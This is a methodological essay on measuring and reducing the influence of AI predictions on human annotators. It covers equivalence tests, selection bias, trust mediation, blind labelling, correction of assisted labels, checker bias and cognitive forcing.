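A result of "no significant difference" means only that zero is among the values compatible with the data. With 20 people per group, as in the later experiments by Cohen and colleagues, an estimate of 1 point would have an interval from about −6 to 8 points. That result would be compatible both with an explanation that adds 5 points and with one that adds nothing.

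In their staged study, Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the explanations depended on the AI being right. They found no significant interaction, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.37 to 1.86. The explanations could therefore have been much less helpful when the AI was right than when it was wrong, or considerably more helpful. They rightly advise caution about this result.

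Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a version with two one-sided tests. Researchers first set a margin equal to the smallest effect they would care about. One test then checks whether the data rule out a benefit as large as the margin, and the other whether they rule out an equally large harm. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

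Suppose a team decides before the study that an explanation is worth its extra reading time only if it changes accuracy by at least 3 points. The study finds that people with the explanation are 0.8 points more accurate.

| People per group | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8 points | −5.4 to 7.0 | Undecided |
| 300 | 1.0 points | −0.8 to 2.4 | Effect smaller than 3 points |

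Neither study finds a significant difference from zero, but only the larger one gives good evidence that the explanation adds little. If the true effect is zero, a study with about 275 people per group has an 80% chance of providing such evidence.

An effect can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. Haag's average of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 1.1 points here, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.9. By this team's standard, the effect of explanations is real but too small to matter.

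The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, so researchers need to justify it without relying on their results. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale is the smallest change that patients with back pain describe as feeling slightly better. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* instead sets the margin at the effect that an earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting. For an earlier study with 20 people per group, this would be about 5.8 points. Ruling out an effect of that size would show that the earlier study was too small to reliably detect any real effect, but a labelling team might still want to know about a 4-point gain.

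### Selecting cases after the display has had its effect

Researchers often want to remove careless answers, but doing so can make an explanation seem to affect accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose an explanation has no influence on accuracy. Half of the annotators are careful and get 80% of cases right, and half are hasty and get 60% right. The researchers drop every answer that took less than ten seconds. Without explanations, the hasty annotators answer in five seconds, so only the careful ones remain and accuracy is 80%. With explanations, even the hasty annotators take twelve seconds because they have to scroll past the text, so everyone remains and accuracy is 70%. The explanation therefore seems to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points.

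Selecting answers by final confidence causes the same problem. Suppose people judge 100 cases. They get 90% right on the 40 they know well and half right on the other 60. Without explanations, they feel confident only about the 40. Explanations make them confident about 30 of the others too, without changing any answers. Accuracy on confident answers then falls from 90% to 73%.

In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) found that 35 of 75 experiments in leading political science journals selected participants based on, or controlled for, a variable the treatment could have changed. They show that the resulting bias can go in either direction and that a larger sample doesn't remove it.

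In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, for example, one group could change the features the model had detected and see whether its prediction changed, but 30 of the 86 people in that group never did. With everyone included, the group was 83% accurate and did not differ significantly from people who saw only the label (p = .637). Without those 30 people, its accuracy rose to 86% and the difference became significant (p = .049). But the comparison group still included its less engaged members, because people who saw only the label had nothing to interact with and so could not be excluded on the same basis.

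Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement in the email study. However, the exclusion did move the email result in the same direction, raising the odds of a right answer in the interactive group from 1.15 to 1.41 times those in the label-only group, although neither difference was significant.

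Attention checks can also bias the comparison between groups. In the sparrow study, 130 of the 196 people who failed one were in the group without AI help. Bogani and colleagues suggest that these people weren't used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions. Removing them may have left that group unusually attentive, which would make the AI's help look less useful than it was.

Marusich and colleagues dropped answers that took unusually long for the person who gave them, although response times differed between explanation types. This removed only 2.3% of answers, so it probably made little difference.

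The safe approach is to compare all participants in their randomly assigned groups, and to select participants or cases based only on what happened before the display. For example, Spillner and colleagues analysed cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. This selection is safe because an explanation that appears later can't have changed the first answer. Attention checks can likewise come before the first prediction.

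Asking people about attitudes such as trust in AI before they see the display may influence how they respond to it. Asking a week earlier, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues did in their study of greenhouse gas figures, should reduce this risk.

### Did trust cause the change?

Studies of explanations often measure trust, but higher trust and accuracy among people who saw explanations don't show that explanations improved accuracy by increasing trust. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, average trust was 3.17 among people who saw only the AI's recommendations and 3.56 among those who also saw explanations. People with explanations were also right more often (74% compared with 68%). They may have come to trust the AI because they were doing well, or the explanations may have affected trust and accuracy separately.

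A mediation analysis is meant to divide an explanation's total effect into an indirect effect, which works through trust, and a direct effect, which doesn't. The indirect effect is the difference between the answers a person gives when she sees the explanation and the answers she would give if she saw it but had the level of trust she would have had without it. No one can observe the second set of answers, because a person who sees the explanation also has the level of trust that results from seeing it.

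Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, sets out two assumptions that would fill the gap:

1. Nothing that affects trust or answers also affects who sees the explanation. Random assignment guarantees this.
2. Among people in the same group with the same measured background, nothing else affects both trust and answers. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because researchers assigned the explanations and not the trust.

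Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.4 points on a five-point scale and accuracy by 4 percentage points, but trust has no effect on accuracy. People who know the subject well are both more trusting and more accurate, so within each group an extra point of trust goes with 5 more percentage points of accuracy. A standard mediation analysis would multiply 0.4 by 5 and wrongly attribute 2 of the 4 percentage points to trust. Measuring people's knowledge beforehand would solve this problem, but trust and accuracy could still share another cause that no one measured.

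Researchers could also try to change trust at random, for instance by giving people different reports of the model's past accuracy. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* warns that even randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is not enough. One reason is that the people whose trust responds to explanations may not be the people whose answers depend on trust. Reporting trust as a separate outcome is usually better. Researchers who do run a mediation analysis should show how strong an unmeasured common cause of trust and answers would have to be to overturn the result.

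### What to register before collecting data

Registering the analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing, even unintentionally, the version that gives the most interesting result. The plan should state:

- **The main effect**, such as the explanation given the prediction, with its outcome and scale.
- **The statistical model**, including the random effects and what to do if the software can't estimate them all.
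- **The sample**, meaning the number of people, cases and model errors, the assumptions behind those numbers, and when recruitment will stop.
- **The equivalence margin** and the reason for it.
- **The exclusion rules**, based only on what happens before people see the display.
- **The comparisons**, including those between right and wrong predictions, and any correction for testing several.
- **The exploratory analyses**, including any that involve trust, confidence or reading time.

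## Collecting labels that depend less on the model

The surest way to keep a model's predictions from influencing people's labels is not to show them. But assistance can make labelling faster, and sometimes more accurate, so a team has to decide how much independence is worth paying for. From strongest to weakest, the main procedures are:

1. **Fully blind labelling.** Annotators never see the model's output.
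2. **Blind first answers.** Annotators label each case alone, and the team saves that answer. The model's label appears only afterwards, for review.
3. **A random blind share.** Annotators see the model's label for most cases but judge a random selection without it, which shows how far the assisted labels have shifted.
4. **Statistical correction.** The team uses a sample of blind labels to adjust the assisted ones.

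Suppose a label takes 10 seconds with the model's prediction in view and 20 seconds without it. For 10,000 cases, the costs would be:

| Procedure | Annotators' time |
|---|---|
| All assisted, with no check | 27.8 hours |
| Fully blind | 55.6 hours |
| Blind first answers, then 10 seconds of review for the 20% that differ from the model's | 61.1 hours |
| 500 blind cases, the rest assisted | 29.2 hours |
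| All assisted, plus second, blind labels for 500 cases | 30.6 hours |

The time that model suggestions save varies a lot. The policy experts in the study by Choi and colleagues worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, while the crowdworkers in the study by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster. A team should time labelling with and without suggestions in a pilot before giving up blind labelling.

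### Blind first answers

In *WhoSaidIt*, a project at the language-learning company Duolingo, one trained annotator per language labelled short texts for attributes of the speaker, such as being a parent. A senior expert then reviewed some randomly chosen cases and some where the annotator and a language model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The researchers didn't test whether this review reduced anchoring.

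The random checks matter because reviewing only disagreements can move binary labels only towards the model. Suppose annotators and a model disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer sides with the model on 100 of them. Agreement rises from 80% to 90%, but no one has checked the other 800 cases for mistakes that the annotators and the model share. The team should therefore save the annotators' first answers and score the model against them.

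People working alone miss things. The project compared older labels, which people had assigned in large batches, with the revised ones. For eight of the nine attributes, more than 90% of the older positive labels were right, but for most attributes people had found only about half of the cases they should have marked. The language model found some of the cases they had missed. These figures probably exaggerate how much people miss in general, because the researchers chose many cases where the model disagreed with the older labels, and some labels changed only because the guidelines had changed.

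Asking people for an answer before they see the model's prediction protects the labels only if that first answer is kept, because the final answer can still depend on the prediction. In the student dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction immediately.

### An audit with a blind share

Suppose a team randomly assigns 500 cases to blind labelling and 500 to assisted labelling. It runs the model on all 1,000 and stores the predictions. Annotators match the stored prediction in 60% of the blind cases and 75% of the assisted ones. The standard error of the difference is

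√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.029

The difference is therefore 15 points, with a 95% interval from 9.3 to 20.7. The interval should be wider if only a few people labelled the data, but the shift is probably real. Disagreement with the model fell from 40% to 25%, so showing the prediction removed about three eighths of the disagreements.

The next step is to find out whether this made the labels better or worse. An expert can do this by judging only the 325 cases where the annotator and the model disagree (200 blind and 125 assisted), without knowing which label came from whom. In each half of the audit,

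annotators' accuracy = model's accuracy + share of cases where only the annotator is right − share where only the model is right

The team assigned the cases at random, so the model's accuracy should be about the same in both halves and cancel out when the team compares them. The table shows two possible results for the assisted half.

| | Only annotator right | Only model right | Annotators' lead over the model |
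|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 120 | 80 | 8 points |
| Assisted, if people switch indiscriminately | 75 | 50 | 5 points |
| Assisted, if people switch mostly when the model is right | 90 | 35 | 11 points |

Assistance lowers accuracy by 3 points in the second row and raises it by 3 in the third. The margin of error for this comparison is about 7 points either way, so an audit large enough to detect the model's influence may be too small to show whether that influence lowered accuracy. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,700 cases in each half.

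In the meantime, the team's approach should depend on what the labels are for. If they will be used to score this model, the team should use only the 500 blind ones, where agreement was 60%, with a margin of about 4 points. For other purposes, it could keep the assistance but check whether the shift is concentrated in a few categories and, if so, hide the predictions for those. It should also keep collecting some blind labels, since annotators may come to rely on the model more or less with experience. Ideally, these labels would come from people who haven't worked with the model, because its influence can carry over to blind labeling.

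### Why agreement between annotators is the wrong test

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, looked for anchoring by measuring how often annotators agreed with one another. They were building a dataset of posts that combine text and a picture, including some that are hateful only when the two are taken together. Annotators assigned each post to one of six categories. As hints, they saw AI-generated labels and explanations for the text alone and the picture alone.

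Sun and colleagues then asked the same annotators to label 500 new posts without hints. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement with one another (Fleiss' kappa) was .59 with hints and .57 without. The researchers concluded that the hints did little to reinforce the models' predictions.

But people can move towards a model without agreeing more with each other. This invented example has two annotators, 100 posts and two possible labels:

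| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators match the model | 50 posts | 65 posts |
| Neither matches the model | 30 posts | 15 posts |
| Only one matches the model | 20 posts | 20 posts |
| Agreement between annotators | 80% | 80% |
| Average agreement with the model | 60% | 75% |

If the model's predictions strongly influenced everyone, people would often agree more with each other too, as the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels did. The similar kappas are therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

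After filtering, kappa was .94 in both conditions. This adds no evidence, because the researchers had removed posts on which annotators hadn't reached a consensus, so agreement on the rest had to be high. In the main dataset, they also dropped 276 generated posts whose consensus label didn't match their intended meaning. The final labels therefore depend on the design of the posts, whether or not annotators saw hints.

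A better test would measure how often people's labels match the hints in each condition. To do this, the researchers could generate hints for the 500 blind posts too, but keep them hidden. Since the hints cover the text and the picture separately, the researchers would need a rule for combining them, such as counting a post as hateful if either part is. The researchers should also assign posts to the conditions at random and use annotators who haven't already worked with hints.

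### Correcting assisted labels

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared labels with the suggestions people had seen. They relabelled four image collections used to test object detectors. At least 11 annotators judged whether each object belonged to a proposed class, such as "cup", and chose another class if it didn't. The proposed classes came from earlier annotators, but the method works the same way for a model's predictions.

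For small random samples of objects, other annotators chose a class without seeing a proposal, which took about twice as long. Each sample had 1,000 objects. There was one sample per collection, except for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, which had one for each of its 11 groups of classes. The table shows how often annotators chose the proposed class in some of these samples.

| Objects | No proposal | With proposal | With proposal, after correction |
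|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC, everyday scenes | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| COCO, animals | 78.4% | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| KITTI, street scenes | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The proposals had a large effect on kitchen objects and accessories, but there was no sign of a positive effect on people or in KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how ambiguous the objects are and how distinct the classes are. They describe the bias in Cityscapes as small, though at 6.1 points it is close to the 7.0 points in Pascal VOC. A team therefore can't use an estimate of the bias from another dataset, even one with similar images.

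The correction for kitchen objects multiplies the proposed class's share of the votes by 0.3, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. If 9 of 11 annotators accept "cup", its share falls from 82% to 57%. If all 11 accept it, the share stays at 100%, so the method can't correct an object when the proposal has swayed everyone. The researchers used half of the blind labels to choose the form and strength of the correction separately for each sample, picking the version that brought the assisted labels closest to those blind labels.

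This removed more than half of the average shift for kitchen objects and Pascal VOC, but only about a tenth for Cityscapes. It corrected the labels of individual objects much less. For kitchen objects, the average distance between an object's assisted and blind labels fell by only 9%. However, some of that distance comes from chance differences between the two groups of annotators, which no correction can remove. The published results include the objects used to choose the correction, so they may slightly overstate how well it works.

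Part of the estimated bias may come from the design of the blind task rather than from the proposals. That task mixed objects from all classes so that annotators couldn't get into the habit of giving the same answer.

If a team only needs a total, such as the share of posts that are hateful, it doesn't have to correct individual labels. It can have other people label a random sample of the assisted cases blind, and calculate

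corrected share = assisted share in all cases + (blind share − assisted share in the sample)

Suppose assisted annotators label 38% of 10,000 posts hateful. In a random sample of 500 of those posts, 37% are hateful according to the assisted labels and 30% according to the blind labels. The corrected share is 38 + (30 − 37) = 31%. If the two sets of labels differ on 15% of the sample, the margin of error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 points from the 500 blind labels alone. The 10,000 assisted labels add only a little precision in this example.

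### When the people checking share a bias

Having a second person check each label may not help if both people have seen the same prediction. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem and proposes a method for quality control.

Suppose checkers normally approve 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If their judgements are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is right by 4, so three approvals raise the probability from 50% to over 98%. But if the checkers share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, they might also approve a particular wrong label 80% of the time. Their approvals of that label are then no evidence that it is right. Yang and colleagues prove that a procedure that ignores the bias assigns an ever higher probability to a wrong label if the bias leads checkers to approve it more than half the time.

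A procedure that allows for the bias remains uncertain. Suppose the label initially has a 70% chance of being right and there is a 30% chance that the checkers share the bias. If 80% of a long series of checks are approvals, the probability that the label is right settles at

0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

More checks of the same kind won't change this. Collecting a new label, rather than another opinion on the old one, can help if the bias affects new labels differently. In annotation work, that would usually mean having someone label the item without seeing the prediction.

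After each judgement, the method calculates whether to accept the label, request another check, get a new label, send the case to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. It weighs the resources each step would use against the harm a mistake would do. In the main test, the checkers were language models that read background information, some of it misleading, about 40 factual claims. The method got every final label right, while a version that ignored shared bias made one error.

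The evidence that a team needs the full method is weak. A version that fixed the order of its steps in advance did exactly as well in the main test. A version that tracked the bias and the correctness of the label separately also made no errors and cost only 2.7% more. With lower penalties for errors and unresolved cases, the full method cost 19% more than that simpler version. The test also didn't include human checkers, whose shared biases may be harder to estimate.

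They also found that, on a set of deliberately difficult comparisons between chatbot answers, later judgements by language models supported 68.8% of right initial labels and 68.5% of wrong ones, so paying for more judgements would not have helped tell right labels from wrong ones. A simpler precaution is to make the same comparison on a small set with known answers before paying for a second round of checking.

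### More time and cognitive forcing

Some interventions leave the prediction on the screen and try to change how people use it. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time helps. In their first experiment, 47 crowdworkers practised predicting whether students would pass a course, then judged 36 more students while seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers said that the AI was 85% accurate. They secretly reversed correct predictions in eight cases. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds per case and couldn't move on early.

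Disagreement with the reversed predictions rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 seconds, while disagreement on the other cases stayed near 10%. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the trend corresponds to an increase of about 1.5 to 27 points over those 15 seconds.

The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Some groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

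| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds on every case | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds on these cases | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence described as "low" or "high" | 43.8% |

Extra time alone recovered only about 1 of the 25 points that people lost by seeing the prediction. Extra time and the description of confidence together recovered about 7, but no group saw the description without the change in timing, so the description may account for most of that gain. Overall accuracy was about 61% to 62% in every group. Extra time therefore looks like a poor remedy, especially for a labelling team that pays by the hour.

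Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they can simply accept an AI's answer, for example by withholding it until they have committed to their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to the review of earlier work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

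Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites a study in which showing only part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. A team that uses any of these interventions still needs a blind share to measure how much the predictions still influence its labels.

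### When assisted labels are acceptable

Assisted labels are a reasonable choice when the task has answers that someone can check, the model is better than the annotators, and no one will use the labels to score that model.

When answers can be checked, the team can measure whether assistance improves accuracy. A question such as whether a joke is offensive has no answer key, and differences between annotators may be part of what the dataset should record. A model can pull all the annotators towards one view, and the team couldn't detect this by measuring accuracy.

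For its predictions to improve labels, the model has to be more accurate than the annotators on the cases where the two disagree, since those are the main cases where a prediction can change a label. The students who labelled German tweets benefited from suggestions that were right 97% of the time. The fact-checking model in the Gemini experiments was more accurate than raters overall, but less accurate than them on the sentences where its confidence was low. A team with such a model could show its predictions on the easier cases, and for the rest either collect blind labels or show only the evidence.

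Labels that people made with a model's suggestions can greatly inflate that model's score, and they can favour related models that make similar mistakes. Training the same model on them is also risky, because any errors that annotators didn't correct enter its training data. For every label, the dataset should record whether the annotator saw a prediction and, if so, which one, so that later users can separate the blind labels from the assisted ones.
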